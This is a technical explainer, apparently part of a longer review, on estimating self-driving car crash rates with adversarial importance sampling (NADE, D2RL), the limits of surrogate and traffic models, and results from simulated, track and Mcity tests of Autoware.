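A second later, the same car is in front of the vehicle under test and may again be the most critical vehicle. If it brakes hard, which has a probability of 0.01 in ordinary traffic and 0.5 in the test, the new ratio is 0.01/0.5, or 0.02. Multiplying by this ratio reduces the episode's weight from 0.00025 to 0.000005, so a crash at this point counts as 1/200,000 of a crash.

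### Two vehicles on a simulated highway

Feng and colleagues modelled ordinary traffic using data from the Michigan Safety Pilot and a second University of Michigan project, in which 108 drivers used 16 instrumented Honda Accords. They kept only daylight driving on dry highways at 20 to 40 metres per second, which gave about 186 million data points and 14,000 lane changes. They used the frequency of each manoeuvre in each type of situation as its probability in the naturalistic driving environment (NDE).

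The tests used two simulated vehicles in 400-metre episodes. One followed two standard models of human driving, the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM) for speed and MOBIL for lane changes. The other learned to drive by deep reinforcement learning. Each test stopped when the relative half-width of the confidence interval reached 0.3.

| | Formula-based vehicle | Trained vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| Miles per crash | 513,000 | 1.54 million |
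| Tests in the NDE | 43.9 million | 141 million |
| Tests in the NADE | 87,400 | 23,200 |
| Ratio | About 500 | About 6,000 |

The two environments gave the same crash rates within this precision. For the trained vehicle, the rates also agreed for each of five crash types, such as rear-end collisions and sideswipes during a lane change. Comparing each type is useful because errors in different types could cancel in the total.

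Calculating criticality took little extra time. On 500 processor cores, the NDE test of the formula-based vehicle took 19 hours, and the NADE test took just over three minutes with ε = 0.5.

The NADE changed traffic sparsely, as the theory requires. The nearest background vehicles made 351 to 381 decisions per mile, and the NADE altered five to seven of them (about 1.6%), or fewer than two per 400-metre episode.

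Even so, the trained vehicle crashed in 4.6% of NADE episodes. If all the crashes had equal weights, about 620 tests would have been enough at 90% confidence. Naive Monte Carlo needs about 30 crashes, but NADE needed over 1,000, from 23,200 tests, because many of its crashes have tiny weights and add little information.

The size of the reduction in tests is uncertain. In a separate experiment with ten repetitions for each of three values of ε, the trained vehicle needed 2,270 to 9,400 tests on average, well below the 23,200 in the main result. With 2,270 tests, the reduction would be about 62,000-fold rather than 6,000-fold. These averages may be lower because some repetitions met the stopping rule before any crash with a large weight had occurred. Feng and colleagues recommend ε = 0.5 as a compromise between speed and robustness.

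### Errors in the surrogate

The surrogate in these experiments also used IDM and MOBIL. According to the supplement by Feng and colleagues, it differed from the formula-based vehicle only in its settings, such as a following distance of 1.5 seconds instead of 1.2, and in making its lane changes partly at random. The trained vehicle works quite differently from the surrogate, yet it needed about a quarter as many tests in the NADE as the formula-based one. This suggests that a surrogate's similarity in design to the vehicle being tested is a poor guide to how well the surrogate will work.

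If an error in the surrogate gives a dangerous manoeuvre a criticality of zero, only the ε part of the mixture can produce that manoeuvre. Its test probability is then ε times its ordinary probability, so it occurs less often than in ordinary traffic and has a ratio of 1/ε. These ratios multiply across critical moments, so after five of them the weight can reach 2⁵ = 32 with ε = 0.5, or 100,000 with ε = 0.1. A defensive mixture over whole episodes would cap the weight at 1/ε, regardless of their length.

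As with the debris crashes, most of the saving disappears if the NADE fails to make even a small share of crashes more common. If a tenth of the crash rate comes from such crashes, which have a weight of about 1, then the average weight w̄ is at least 0.1 and the true saving over naive Monte Carlo is at most tenfold. A test of 23,200 episodes would almost certainly contain none of those crashes, and its estimate would settle about 10% too low. The comparison with the NDE doesn't rule out such an error in the 2021 experiments, since both estimates had a margin of 30%.

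Crashes in routine driving may be common. Liu and colleagues cite a study in which over 90% of autonomous vehicles' crashes happened without unusual road conditions or dangerous behavior beforehand. If a vehicle fails in routine driving, making other drivers more dangerous does little to reveal the failure. Liu and colleagues therefore pair the NADE with a separate test of basic competence in predefined scenarios. The surrogate they use in the NADE is a calibrated model of human driving, so it may miss mistakes that people rarely make.

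Yang, Sun and colleagues (2022) tried to make the method less dependent on one surrogate. In *Adaptive Safety Evaluation for Connected and Automated Vehicles with Sparse Control Variates*, they point out that the NADE does not account for differences between the surrogate and the vehicle being tested. They added a mixture of surrogates and sparse control variates, which made overtaking tests about ten times faster again.

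Testers can also correct the surrogate while the test is running. Yang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Intelligent Resilience Testing for Decision-Making Agents with Dual-Mode Surrogate Adaptation*, train a neural network to predict which states lead to failure and retrain it on the results as they arrive. When there are too few results for retraining, they reweight a mixture of simpler models. A share ε of the tests still comes from ordinary traffic. They report gains mainly in finding failures, not in estimating how often failures happen.

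### Crashes that need two attackers

The NADE alters at most one vehicle at a time. Feng and colleagues justify this with US crash records for 2018, in which crashes involving one or two vehicles accounted for about 91.5% of fatal injuries. This figure supports the choice less than it seems to, because it includes single-vehicle crashes, which no change to background traffic would make more common. A collision between two vehicles may also depend on a third, such as one blocking the lane the vehicle under test would have swerved into.

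The selected vehicle can change from one second to the next, so different vehicles can attack in sequence. In one published example, the vehicle under test changes lanes to avoid a car that cuts in, then hits another car that cuts in.

Simultaneous attacks are harder to produce. Suppose a crash requires two cars to cut in from opposite sides in the same second, and each normally does so with a probability of 1 in 1,000. Both then cut in once in a million such moments. If the NADE raises one probability to 0.4, the combination occurs once in 2,500 moments, and if it could raise both, about once in six. But it may raise neither, because a surrogate that can always avoid a single cut-in by swerving gives each car a criticality of zero, even when the tested car cannot avoid both at once.

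Feng and colleagues say that extending the method to several vehicles is straightforward. The formula for the weight does extend easily, with one more ratio for each altered decision, but the search for dangerous manoeuvres grows faster. With eight nearby vehicles, the surrogate has to assess 8 × 33 = 264 individual manoeuvres at each step. To assess joint manoeuvres by two vehicles, it has to cover 28 pairs with 33² = 1,089 combinations each, or about 30,000 in total.

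### Danger that builds up slowly

A crash can also result from a series of moves that are each fairly ordinary. Suppose it happens only if the car ahead brakes mildly for ten seconds in a row, and the probability of mild braking in ordinary traffic is 0.2 each second. The series then has a probability of 0.2¹⁰, or about 1 in 10 million. If the surrogate detects the danger from the start and the test raises each probability to 0.8, the series occurs in about 11% of episodes, each with a weight of 0.25¹⁰, or about one millionth. If the surrogate detects the danger only in the last two seconds, the test raises only those two probabilities, and the series is just 16 times as common as in ordinary traffic.

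The method handles this well for two cars in the same lane, because the car-following calculation traces danger back from the crash over many steps. It is weaker on lane changes, because the 2021 version predicts only one second of them before applying the car-following results, so it can miss a manoeuvre that becomes dangerous only after several more lane changes. The episodes are also short. Driving 400 metres at 20 to 40 metres per second takes 10 to 20 seconds, so a situation that needs a minute to develop can occur only if it is already well advanced when the episode begins.

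## Can a neural network learn when background vehicles should attack?

A neural network can learn how likely an attack should be at each dangerous moment. Feng and colleagues trained one in their 2023 *Nature* paper, using a method called dense deep reinforcement learning (D2RL). As in the 2021 NADE, a hand-built criticality measure picks the background vehicle and its dangerous manoeuvre, and all other vehicles drive as in ordinary traffic. The NADE used a fixed formula to set how strongly the test favours that manoeuvre, but in D2RL the network sets this from the positions and speeds of the vehicle under test and its neighbours.

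### What the network controls

The simulated traffic advances in steps of 0.1 seconds. Call the selected vehicle's dangerous manoeuvre u*. At each critical step, the network gives it a probability a between 0.001 and 0.999, and the vehicle's other manoeuvres share the remaining 1 − a in their ordinary proportions. The step then multiplies the episode's weight by

- P(u* | s)/a if the vehicle makes the dangerous manoeuvre,
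- (1 − P(u* | s))/(1 − a) if it does anything else.

For a cut-in with an ordinary probability of 0.0001, setting a to 0.4 gives a ratio of 0.00025 when the car cuts in and about 1.67 when it doesn't. Since a never reaches 0 or 1, every manoeuvre that ordinary traffic can produce remains possible. The estimate is therefore unbiased within the traffic model even if the network is poorly trained.

Training affects only the number of tests needed, but that effect can be large. If a is 0.999, the weight grows almost 1,000-fold each time the vehicle doesn't attack.

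### Why ordinary reinforcement learning stalls

Reinforcement learning adjusts a network so that choices followed by high rewards become more likely. Each choice of a manoeuvre u in state s contributes a term to the adjustment:

X = R̂(s, u) · ∇π(u | s)/π(u | s).

Here π(u | s) is the probability the network gives to u, ∇π describes how that probability changes with the network's internal settings, and R̂ is an estimate of the reward that will follow.

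Most training batches contain no crash, and the crashes that do occur are hard to learn from. At 30 metres per second, a 400-metre episode lasts about 130 steps, so a network that controls eight vehicles makes over 1,000 choices. Perhaps three of them led to the crash, but training rewards all of them. With enough crashes, the effects of the irrelevant choices would average out, but training produces too few.

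Bootstrapping adds to the difficulty. Most algorithms estimate the value of one state partly from their estimate for the next, which reduces the amount of data they need. These estimates are random numbers at the start of training, and with almost no crashes to correct them, the algorithm keeps updating one random number from another.

### Cutting out the uncritical steps

Feng and colleagues delete uncritical states, which the network can't learn from. They define a state as uncritical if the expected reward is the same whichever manoeuvre follows. An empty road is uncritical, and so is a state in which a crash is unavoidable.

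Deleting these states doesn't change the average adjustment. If R(s) is the expected reward in an uncritical state, the average contribution of that state is

Σ π(u | s) · R(s) · ∇π(u | s)/π(u | s) = R(s) · ∇Σ π(u | s) = R(s) · ∇1 = 0,

because the probabilities always add up to one. The state contributes nothing on average, but it does add noise.

D2RL then connects each remaining critical state directly to the next one. In one published example, a car cuts in and forces the vehicle under test to brake, which lets a second car change lanes 2.8 seconds later and collide with it. There are 28 uncritical steps between the two manoeuvres. If each step passes back 95% of the information about the outcome, only about 23% reaches the first cut-in. With the 28 steps removed, 95% reaches it. D2RL also removes episodes with no critical states from the training data.

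The variance theorem puts a figure on the reduction in noise. Let c be 1 in a critical state and 0 elsewhere, let ρ be the proportion of steps that are critical, and let m be the average of X for one of the network's settings. D2RL replaces X with cX, which has the same average, so

Var(cX) = E[cX²] − m² ≤ E[X²] − m² = Var(X).

Removing uncritical steps can therefore never increase the variance. To show how much it falls, the theorem assumes that X² is unrelated to whether a state is critical. Then E[cX²] = ρE[X²], and

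Var(cX) ≤ ρ · Var(X).

If 99.3% of steps are uncritical, the variance falls by a factor of at least 1/0.007, or about 140.

Feng and colleagues defend the assumption only for early training, when the network's values are random and therefore similar everywhere. Once the network has learned which states are dangerous, X² will probably be larger in critical states, so removing the non-critical states will reduce the variance less. This may not matter much, because the ordinary method gets stuck early in training.

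The theorem also requires every deleted state to be uncritical. In practice, the team identifies uncritical states with the criticality measure, which looks ahead over a short period, such as one second, and is meant to keep too many states rather than too few. If a critical state is deleted by mistake, the network learns a worse proposal distribution. The likelihood-ratio weights still keep the crash-rate estimate unbiased, but the test may need far more episodes.

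### Eight cars trying to cause a crash

The team first compared the two kinds of training on a falsification task. On a three-lane highway, a network controlled the eight background vehicles closest to the vehicle under test. Each vehicle had 33 manoeuvres to choose from every 0.1 seconds, which gave the eight vehicles about 1.4 trillion combinations per step. The reward was 20 for a crash and 0 otherwise. Both versions used proximal policy optimisation, a standard algorithm, and differed only in whether they kept the uncritical data.

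D2RL removed 80.5% of whole episodes and 99.3% of all steps. Its network learned to make crashes much more frequent, while the ordinary version never improved. In one crash, three cars surrounded the vehicle under test. In another, the vehicle under test swerved to avoid a car that cut in and hit a different car in the next lane.

This is good evidence that removing uncritical steps makes learning possible. But the reward ignored how likely each manoeuvre was, so the higher crash frequency isn't an estimate of the crash rate in ordinary traffic.

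### A reward that makes the estimate precise

Estimating the crash rate needs a different reward, which Feng and colleagues derive from the variance of the estimator. Let q be the proposal distribution that the network is learning and w_q = p/q its weight. The variance of one weighted result is

E_q[I · w_q²] − μ².

The crash rate μ doesn't depend on q, so the network only has to minimise the first term. Suppose the training episodes come from another distribution b, with weight w_b = p/b. Writing the first term as a sum and multiplying and dividing by b gives

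E_q[I · w_q²] = Σ I · p²/q = Σ b · I · (p/q) · (p/b) = E_b[I · w_q · w_b].

The network should make this average as small as possible, so the reward for an episode is its negative:

r(x) = −I(x) · w_q(x) · w_b(x).

The reward is zero for an episode without a crash and negative for every crash. The penalty is large only if the proposal gives that crash a large weight, which means that the proposal makes it too rare. The network can therefore reduce the penalty by making such a crash more common, which suits a test designed to produce crashes. Its probabilities have to add up to one, so it can't make every outcome more common and must find the best compromise.

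In practice, the team rescales the reward and clips it to between −100 and 100. This keeps a single crash from dominating an update, but a crash with a penalty far beyond the limit counts no more than one at the limit.

### Where the training episodes should come from

The simplest choice for b is q itself, so that the network trains on episodes from its own current proposal. This is called on-policy training, and it fails here. If a kind of crash happens once in a million ordinary episodes and is still just as rare in the proposal, its weight w_q is 1. In 10,000 on-policy episodes, there is only a 1% chance that such a crash occurs and the network receives the penalty of 1. Without that crash, there is no training signal to make the proposal produce more like it.

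Now suppose that training is off-policy, with episodes drawn from a fixed distribution b that produces this crash once in 1,000 episodes, so w_b is 0.001. A set of 10,000 episodes then contains about ten of these crashes, each with a penalty of 1 × 0.001. The average penalty per episode is still one millionth, but nearly every set of 10,000 episodes now includes some of these penalties.

The best choice of b follows from the same reasoning as the perfect proposal in importance sampling. It should be proportional to I · p²/q, the quantity being summed. Since the perfect proposal q* is proportional to I · p, this gives

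b* ∝ q*²/q.

Because of the division by q, the best source of training data favours crashes that the current proposal rarely generates. On-policy training does nearly the opposite, because it draws its data from the proposal itself.

Calculating b* requires knowing q*, so Feng and colleagues instead have the selected vehicle make its dangerous manoeuvre with a probability of 0.01 throughout training and otherwise drive normally. They report that the exact value matters little and that 0.05 and 0.1 are also suitable.

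In Feng and colleagues' experiment, crashes became much more frequent in the on-policy environment as training went on, but tests in that environment underestimated the crash rate. They explain that the network can learn to make crashes that are difficult to evaluate very rare. The estimator can still be technically unbiased, but as in the debris example, a test of practical length almost never includes one of these crashes. The off-policy environment gave the same crash rate as ordinary traffic.

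### Results on simulated roads

The main experiment used 400-metre episodes on the two-lane highway. At the crash rate given earlier, 1.58 × 10⁻⁷ per episode, estimating the crash rate to a relative half-width of 0.3 takes about 190 million ordinary tests (2.706/(1.58 × 10⁻⁷ × 0.09)). D2RL needed 91,000 on average, about 2,100 times fewer. A second vehicle, tested in the same environment without retraining, needed about 1,000 times fewer tests than in ordinary traffic.

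The vehicle crashed in 0.321% of the D2RL episodes, about 20,000 times as often as in the NDE. Dividing one rate by the other gives the mean weight of a crash:

0.000000158/0.00321 ≈ 0.00005.

If every crash had this weight, about 9,300 tests would have been enough. The actual figure is ten times higher because the weights are uneven. Some crashes occur much less often in the test than they would under the ideal proposal, and their large weights make the estimate noisier.

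To check the result, the team ran 234 million ordinary episodes and 3.15 million D2RL episodes. Based on the crash rates, the ordinary set contained about 37 crashes and the D2RL set about 10,100. The two estimates agreed for the total crash rate and, within the precision of the test, for each type of crash, for impact speeds and for near misses. With so few crashes, the ordinary estimate has a margin of about 27%, so the comparison would probably have revealed an underestimate of half the crash rate, but not of a tenth.

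Longer trips are a harder test, because the weights have more chances to multiply. These are the results for the three-lane highway:

| Length of episode | Tests in ordinary traffic | Tests with D2RL | Ratio | Episodes removed in training | Steps removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 m | 100 million | 44,000 | 2,300 | 91.7% | 99.70% |
| 2 km | 25 million | 17,000 | 1,500 | 79.9% | 99.81% |
| 4 km | 9.4 million | 4,500 | 2,100 | 58.9% | 99.74% |
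| 25 km | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940 | 8.8% | 99.76% |

Feng and colleagues chose 25 km because the average one-way commute in the United States is about that long. Nearly every trip of that length has a critical moment, so D2RL can discard few whole episodes, but the share of uncritical steps hardly changes.

Total distance driven is a fairer comparison than the number of tests. In ordinary traffic, the total is roughly 40 to 50 million km at every trip length, as expected if the crash rate per kilometre is constant. With D2RL, it is about 18,000 km for the 4 km episodes and 45,000 km for the 25 km trips.

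The weights may explain the loss of efficiency. A 25 km trip at 30 metres per second has about 8,300 steps, of which roughly 20 are critical. Nineteen critical steps without an attack multiply the weight by about 7 if the attack probability at each step is 0.1, and by about 16,000 if it is 0.4. The network therefore has to keep attacks rare on long trips.

The team also simulated a busy four-armed roundabout in Germany. Ordinary testing would take 8.91 million episodes, about 2,370 times as many as the 3,760 that D2RL took.

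These ratios are similar to those of the hand-built NADE, which reduced the number of tests by factors of about 500 and 6,000 for its two vehicles. The vehicles and traffic models differed, so the comparison doesn't show which method is better. The clearer advance is that testing now covers more kinds of driving, including full-length trips and a roundabout.

The test counts also exclude training the network, which ran on 500 processor cores and used 60,000 time steps of data per update. A tester doesn't have to repeat the training for each vehicle if the same environment works for several, as it did for the two highway vehicles.

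### A real car among virtual traffic

Feng and colleagues then tested a real car, a Lincoln MKZ hybrid running the open-source driving software Autoware. They used two tracks in Michigan: a 4 km highway loop at the American Center for Mobility (ACM), and the urban streets of Mcity, the University of Michigan's test facility. All the other traffic was virtual. Augmented-reality testing of this kind works in a loop:

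1. The real car transmits its position and speed by radio.
2. The simulator puts a copy of the car into its virtual traffic.
3. The virtual vehicles respond, and one of them may attack.
4. The simulator transmits their positions back to the car, in the format that connected vehicles use to exchange safety messages.
5. The car's software plans a response, and the car physically brakes or steers.

The average communication delay was 33 milliseconds, during which a car moving at 30 metres per second travels about one metre. Collisions with virtual cars cause no damage, so the test can include situations that would be too dangerous with real vehicles.

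| Track | Tests with D2RL | Calculated tests in ordinary traffic | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACM highway | 156 | 25 million | About 160,000 |
| Mcity | 117 | 21 million | About 180,000 |

The ratios are far higher than in simulation because the team simplified the traffic. They expected to need around 10,000 laps with the full traffic model, too many for an academic group, so they replaced that model with randomised versions of two standard formulas for following cars and changing lanes. The estimated crash rate applies to that simplified traffic, and the speed-up doesn't carry over to a more realistic model.

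No one drove the 25 million ordinary laps, which would be about 100 million km. The figure implies a crash rate of about 1.2 per million laps, and the D2RL test is the only measurement of that rate for the real car. If that test found only half the true crash rate, the calculated number of ordinary laps would be twice as high as it should be, and the method would look twice as efficient as it is. In the simulated highway experiment, 234 million ordinary episodes provided a check on the estimate, but the track tests had no such check.

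The tests also bypassed the car's perception. The driving software received the positions of the virtual vehicles by radio, so it couldn't overlook one or misjudge its distance, even though the team also drew the vehicles into the front camera's images and could add rain, snow or fog. The tests still show how the planning software behaves in a car with real brakes, steering and delays.

Liu and colleagues used a similar set-up for a few laps of Mcity in their 2026 assessment. They didn't estimate a crash rate from those laps. They also bypassed perception again, though they say the platform can feed the altered images directly into a car's sensing system.

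### What 156 laps can miss

A relative half-width of 0.3 after 156 laps means that at least about 25 of them ended in a crash, since fewer crashes would give a wider interval even with equal weights. The estimate is therefore based on a reasonable number of crashes, but they may not include every important kind.

Suppose another kind of crash happens once in a million ordinary laps, nearly doubling the crash rate, and the test doesn't make it more common. The chance of seeing it in 156 laps is about 1 in 6,400. If it did occur, its weight would be about 1, so it would add 1/156 to the estimate and make it about 2,900 times too high. Otherwise, as with the debris crashes, the confidence interval would give no sign of it.

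Repeating the analysis on the same data can't reveal crashes that the original tests missed. For the simulated highway, Feng and colleagues obtained the average of 91,000 tests by bootstrapping, which means drawing many new samples from the results they already had. A tester also can't easily apply the upper bound that allows for unseen failures, because it requires a limit on the weights. D2RL's attack probability can reach 0.999, so its weights can grow almost 1,000-fold at each critical step.

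The paper's main safeguard is off-policy training, which continues to train the network on crashes that its own proposal undersamples. This works only for crashes that the training distribution makes more common, and that distribution uses the same criticality measure to choose the vehicle and the manoeuvre. If the measure scores a situation as harmless when it is dangerous for the vehicle under test, the crash stays rare in both training and testing.

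Yang and colleagues, including Feng, acknowledged this risk in 2024, writing that the NADE may underestimate the crash rate if the tested vehicle has unsafe states that the surrogate doesn't. This happened in the overtaking test described earlier, where a mixture of three surrogates fixed the problem. The team's proof that the learning process converges assumes that the surrogates together identify every critical state, which a black-box test can't confirm in advance.

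### One probability for one vehicle

In the falsification task, the network controlled eight cars. For estimation, it outputs only the attack probability of the vehicle that the criticality measure has selected. The network learns when and how often a vehicle should attack, but not which vehicle should attack or what that vehicle should do.

Feng and colleagues say they simplified the output to keep training short, and they again call the extension to several vehicles straightforward. But the main experiments don't show whether a network with much more freedom could keep the importance weights under control. The short time step makes the limit of one attacker at a time less severe, because a different vehicle can attack every tenth of a second. Three cars could still surround the vehicle under test by taking turns, provided the measure ranks each move as the most dangerous one available at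 that moment.

The tests also vary only some of the factors that make driving dangerous. The paper cites a model that divides a driving scene into six layers: road geometry, road furniture and rules, temporary changes such as roadworks, moving objects, environmental conditions, and digital information. D2RL covers only road geometry and moving objects, specifically other vehicles, so the estimate excludes crashes caused by ice or a missing sign.

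The authors reply that the method could include weather and other layers, given knowledge of each condition's effects and large-scale data on how often it occurs. That seems right in principle, since a weight can correct for any change whose ordinary probability is known. But a tester would need to know, for example, how often heavy rain coincides with dense traffic and how drivers behave when it does.

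### Later work

No independent group appears to have published a replication of the D2RL results, although Feng and colleagues have made their code and processed data public. In the closest follow-up, a 2024 study, Yang and colleagues adapted dense learning to a table of values, one for each combination of state and manoeuvre, and used it to choose a mixture of surrogates. Their study supports the idea of training only on critical states, but it didn't test the 2023 network. A table also requires dividing all speeds, distances and accelerations into discrete steps, which the team lists as a limitation.

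Like D2RL, *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Rare Event Estimation* (2022) uses reinforcement learning to estimate rare events. It develops methods for systems that make decisions in sequence. One family of methods resembles policy-gradient learning, and another learns values.

Some of the same researchers have since taken other approaches. In 2025, Yang and colleagues wrote that scenario libraries built in advance often fail to generalise to systems that differ from the surrogate, so their method corrects the surrogate during the test. In their 2026 assessment, Liu and colleagues returned to the fixed criticality formula of 2021 instead of using a trained network.

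## How accurate is the model of ordinary traffic behind the estimate?

Likelihood-ratio weights correct for the proposal distribution but not for errors in the traffic model, so the estimate can only be as accurate as p(x), the probability that the model gives to each episode.

### How a traffic error reaches the estimate

Suppose, as in the earlier example, that hard cut-ins and road debris each cause crashes at a rate of 0.00001 per episode. If the traffic model generates hard cut-ins at a third of their real frequency, they contribute only 0.0000033, and the estimate converges to 0.0000133 instead of 0.00002. A confidence interval with a relative half-width of 0.3 already excludes the true rate, and more tests only narrow it around the same wrong value.

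In general, if sₖ is the share of the true crash rate that comes from crashes of kind k, and rₖ is how often the model produces them relative to the real road, then

model's crash rate / true crash rate = Σ sₖ rₖ.

In the example this is 0.5 × 1/3 + 0.5 × 1, or two thirds. An error in a rare manoeuvre that causes most crashes carries over almost fully to the result. Errors in manoeuvres that never lead to a crash have no effect, however common those manoeuvres are.

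An error in the traffic model can reverse the ranking of two vehicles even when both are tested in the same simulated traffic. Suppose that, per million real episodes, vehicle A has 9 crashes from cut-ins and 1 from other causes, while vehicle B has 3 from cut-ins and 4 from other causes. B is safer, with 7 crashes to A's 10. If the model produces cut-ins at a third of their real rate, A has 3 + 1 = 4 crashes and B has 1 + 4 = 5, so A wrongly appears safer.

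A small error that repeats can grow to a factor of three. In the earlier example of slow danger, a car ahead brakes mildly for ten seconds, with a probability of 0.2 each second. If the probability in the model is 0.18 instead, the model produces the whole sequence 0.9¹⁰, or about a third, as often as it should.

A tester who later learns the real frequency of hard cut-ins can correct the estimate without new tests. If they are three times as frequent as in the model, the tester triples the weight of every crash that followed one. The tester can also reuse the stored results to see how the estimate changes over a range of plausible frequencies. This works only for manoeuvres that have a probability above zero in the model. Crashes that follow any other manoeuvre have zero weight, even if they occur in testing.

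### Counting manoeuvres

The most direct way to model ordinary traffic is to count manoeuvres in driving data, as Feng and colleagues did for their 2021 highway model. Counting works well for common manoeuvres but badly for dangerous ones, because they are rare. If a manoeuvre appears ten times in the data, the 95% margin of error on its estimated probability is about 60% of the estimate. A manoeuvre that never appears in 10,000 visits to a situation could still have a probability as high as 3 in 10,000.

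Even large collections of recorded driving contain few dangerous examples. For their separate test of basic competence, Liu and colleagues extracted 11,701 cut-ins from Argoverse 2, a public collection. The hardest 1% is about 117 cut-ins, and one severe enough to happen only once in 10,000 cut-ins would appear about once.

### A learned model of one roundabout

A neural network can generalise from similar situations instead of counting each one separately. *Learning naturalistic driving environment with statistical realism* (Yan, Zou and colleagues, 2023) presents NeuralNDE, a learned model of traffic at a busy two-lane roundabout in Ann Arbor with the fourth-highest crash rate in Michigan. Roadside sensors recorded every vehicle's position 2.5 times a second. The network takes the last two seconds of traffic as input, predicts a distribution over the next movements of all the vehicles,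 and samples from it. A second network, trained to distinguish simulated paths from real ones, helps the first imitate drivers more closely.

The network learned ordinary driving well, but its simulated vehicles crashed far too often because its data contained almost no narrow escapes. The team therefore changed the simulator so that when the next 0.4-second step would produce a crash, it either allows the crash, with a set probability, or uses another network to alter the vehicles' movements and avoid it.

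The team adjusted this probability until the simulated crash rate matched the recorded one:

next probability = current probability × (recorded crash rate / simulated crash rate).

If a probability of 0.5 gives ten times too many crashes, the next attempt uses 0.05. The team then set a separate probability for each crash type to match the mix in police reports. NeuralNDE had 1.25 crashes per 10,000 km in about 15,000 simulated hours, compared with 1.21 at the real roundabout.

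Yan and colleagues fitted the gate to the crash rate and the mix of crash types, so agreement on those two measures is expected. The simulation also came close to the real distributions of crash severity, distances between vehicles in near misses, and post-encroachment time, which is the interval between one vehicle leaving a spot and another entering it. These results are better evidence because the gate was not tuned to them.

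The evidence on crashes still comes from a single place. A second version, for a roundabout in Germany, had only data on normal driving to match. The team also joined a roundabout to a four-way intersection to show that the method could cover a network. The traffic used as real data in that experiment came from SUMO, a widely used simulator that follows hand-written rules, so the result shows that NeuralNDE can imitate SUMO.

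### Adding human error

Sun, Yan and colleagues (2025) use a different method to cover a larger area in *TeraSim*, an open-source traffic simulator built on SUMO. It adds dangerous events to traffic that would otherwise run smoothly. Each event has a trigger, a behavior and a probability. For example, a driver who comes within 20 metres of a car moving at least 5 metres per second more slowly may cause a rear-end collision. Other events involve pedestrians, cyclists and roadworks, so TeraSim covers more kinds of situations than the highway tests did. But somebody has to think of each event and find out how often it happens.

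Liu and colleagues used TeraSim for their Driving Intelligence Test, the part of their October 2026 assessment that estimates a crash rate. The test runs in a simulated copy of Mcity with six signalised intersections, three roundabouts and a 1,000-foot main road. The background cars follow the Intelligent Driver Model, with settings that other researchers had fitted to recorded driving, and change lanes by SUMO's default rules. Liu and colleagues note that such formulas describe crash-free driving, so an added model of human error has to produce the crashes.

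Liu and colleagues add inattention to their simulated drivers. At each time step, every driver has a small probability of ignoring one of the six nearest neighbours for a short time. This can produce a dangerous cut-in, a failure to yield at a roundabout or a collision during a left turn. They cite a US survey of crash causes in which recognition failures, such as inattention, account for about 41% of errors, poor decisions for 33%, poor execution for 11% and sleep for 7%. Their simulated drivers make only recognition errors. A driver who misjudges the speed of the car ahead would probably brake late, whereas one who doesn't see it may not brake at all.

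The team then adjusts how often each lapse occurs. Let Aₖᵢ be the rate of crash type k that error i causes in the simulation, Rₖ the recorded rate of that crash type, and Iᵢ the factor by which the team multiplies error i. The team chooses the factors that minimise

Σₖ |Σᵢ Aₖᵢ Iᵢ − Rₖ|, with each Iᵢ between 0.5 and 2.

These invented numbers, in crashes per million miles, show how it works:

| Crash type | From ignoring the car ahead | From ignoring a car at the side | Simulated total | Recorded |
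|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rear-end | 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| Angle | 0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.2 |

Multiplying the frequency of the first error by 1.5 and that of the second by 0.6 gives 1.5 + 0.3 = 1.8 rear-end crashes and 1.2 angle crashes, an exact match. The calculation assumes that crashes change in proportion to the frequency of the error that causes them, which holds only for small changes, so the team reruns the simulation with the new frequencies and repeats the adjustment. If each round starts from the previous round's values, three rounds could change a frequency by up to a factor of eight.

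### A fit, not a held-out test

After this calibration, the simulation had 2.93 crashes per million miles, compared with 3.00 in Michigan's records for 2016–2021. Liu and colleagues had used the Michigan data from those years to set the error probabilities, according to a May 2025 version of their study. The match therefore shows that the fitting worked, but it would have been close even if the simulated lapses were unlike real ones. Liu and colleagues present it as confirmation that the simulated traffic is realistic. A stronger test would fit the errors at some junctions and predict the crash rate at others.

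The target may also be wrong for the simulated streets. The rate of 3.00 crashes per million miles is an average for all of Michigan, including rural roads and freeways, while Mcity is a dense set of junctions with a 30 mph speed limit in the test. Crash rates vary widely by location. The recorded rate at the Ann Arbor roundabout is equivalent to about 195 crashes per million miles, 65 times the state average. Nobody knows what rate ordinary drivers would have on Mcity's streets, because it is a test track with no record of everyday crashes.

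The two figures may not cover the same events, either. The Michigan figure comes from police reports, which leave out many minor bumps. If the simulator counts every contact between vehicles, matching the two figures makes the simulated drivers too careful.

The simulation also reproduced the mix of crash types and locations in Ann Arbor, though Liu and colleagues had used both in the fitting. For ordinary driving, they report the simulated spread of traffic density, speed and waiting time at lights, but they had no real data to compare with these results.

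### Autoware's crash rate

Liu and colleagues used this traffic to test Autoware.Universe, the current version of the open-source driving software that Feng and colleagues had tested on tracks. Each episode was one lap of Mcity, ending early if the car crashed. The background cars made adversarial maneuvers as in the NADE. The test multiplied the ordinary probability of each predicted collision by 3,000, capping the result at 0.1 at intersections and 0.01 elsewhere. After about 3,500 episodes and 936 hours of computing, the estimated crash rate was 3.01 per 1,000 miles, about 1,000 times the human rate.

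As on the test tracks, the set-up bypassed perception, so the estimate leaves out crashes caused by the car failing to detect something. It also leaves out episodes where the car or simulator behaved abnormally, such as when the car got stuck. Real traffic would still have to get past a stuck car, and might hit it.

In an earlier account of what appears to be the same experiment, Sun and colleagues also report 936 hours of computing, but they give about 6,000 episodes, 4.16 crashes per 1,000 miles and a human rate of 1.86 crashes per million miles. These figures put Autoware's crash rate at about 2,000 times the human rate. The exclusion of abnormal episodes may explain part of the difference between the two accounts. The choice of human benchmark alone changes the ratio by a factor of 1.6.

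None of this changes the main conclusion. If the traffic model produced ten times too many dangerous situations, Autoware would still crash about 100 times as often as a person. Autoware also did poorly on the competence test, which doesn't depend on how often situations occur. It passed 6 of the 14 parts and hit the pedestrian in 79% of the tests in which one crossed away from a crosswalk. For a vehicle about as safe as a person, however, a threefold error in the traffic model would determine whether it appeared safer or more dangerous than human drivers.

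Autoware's crash rate is also high enough to check without importance sampling. Naive Monte Carlo needs 30 crashes for a relative half-width of 0.3, which would take about 10,000 miles of ordinary simulated traffic. At an average of 15 miles per hour in real time, that is about 670 hours, less than the test used. Such a run would check the importance weights but not the traffic model.

The test also exposed three faults:

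- **Getting stuck:** when another car edged into a small roundabout, Autoware planned a new path around it and then stopped for good. This happened only when the two cars were in a particular position relative to each other. The developers fixed the fault after the team reported it.
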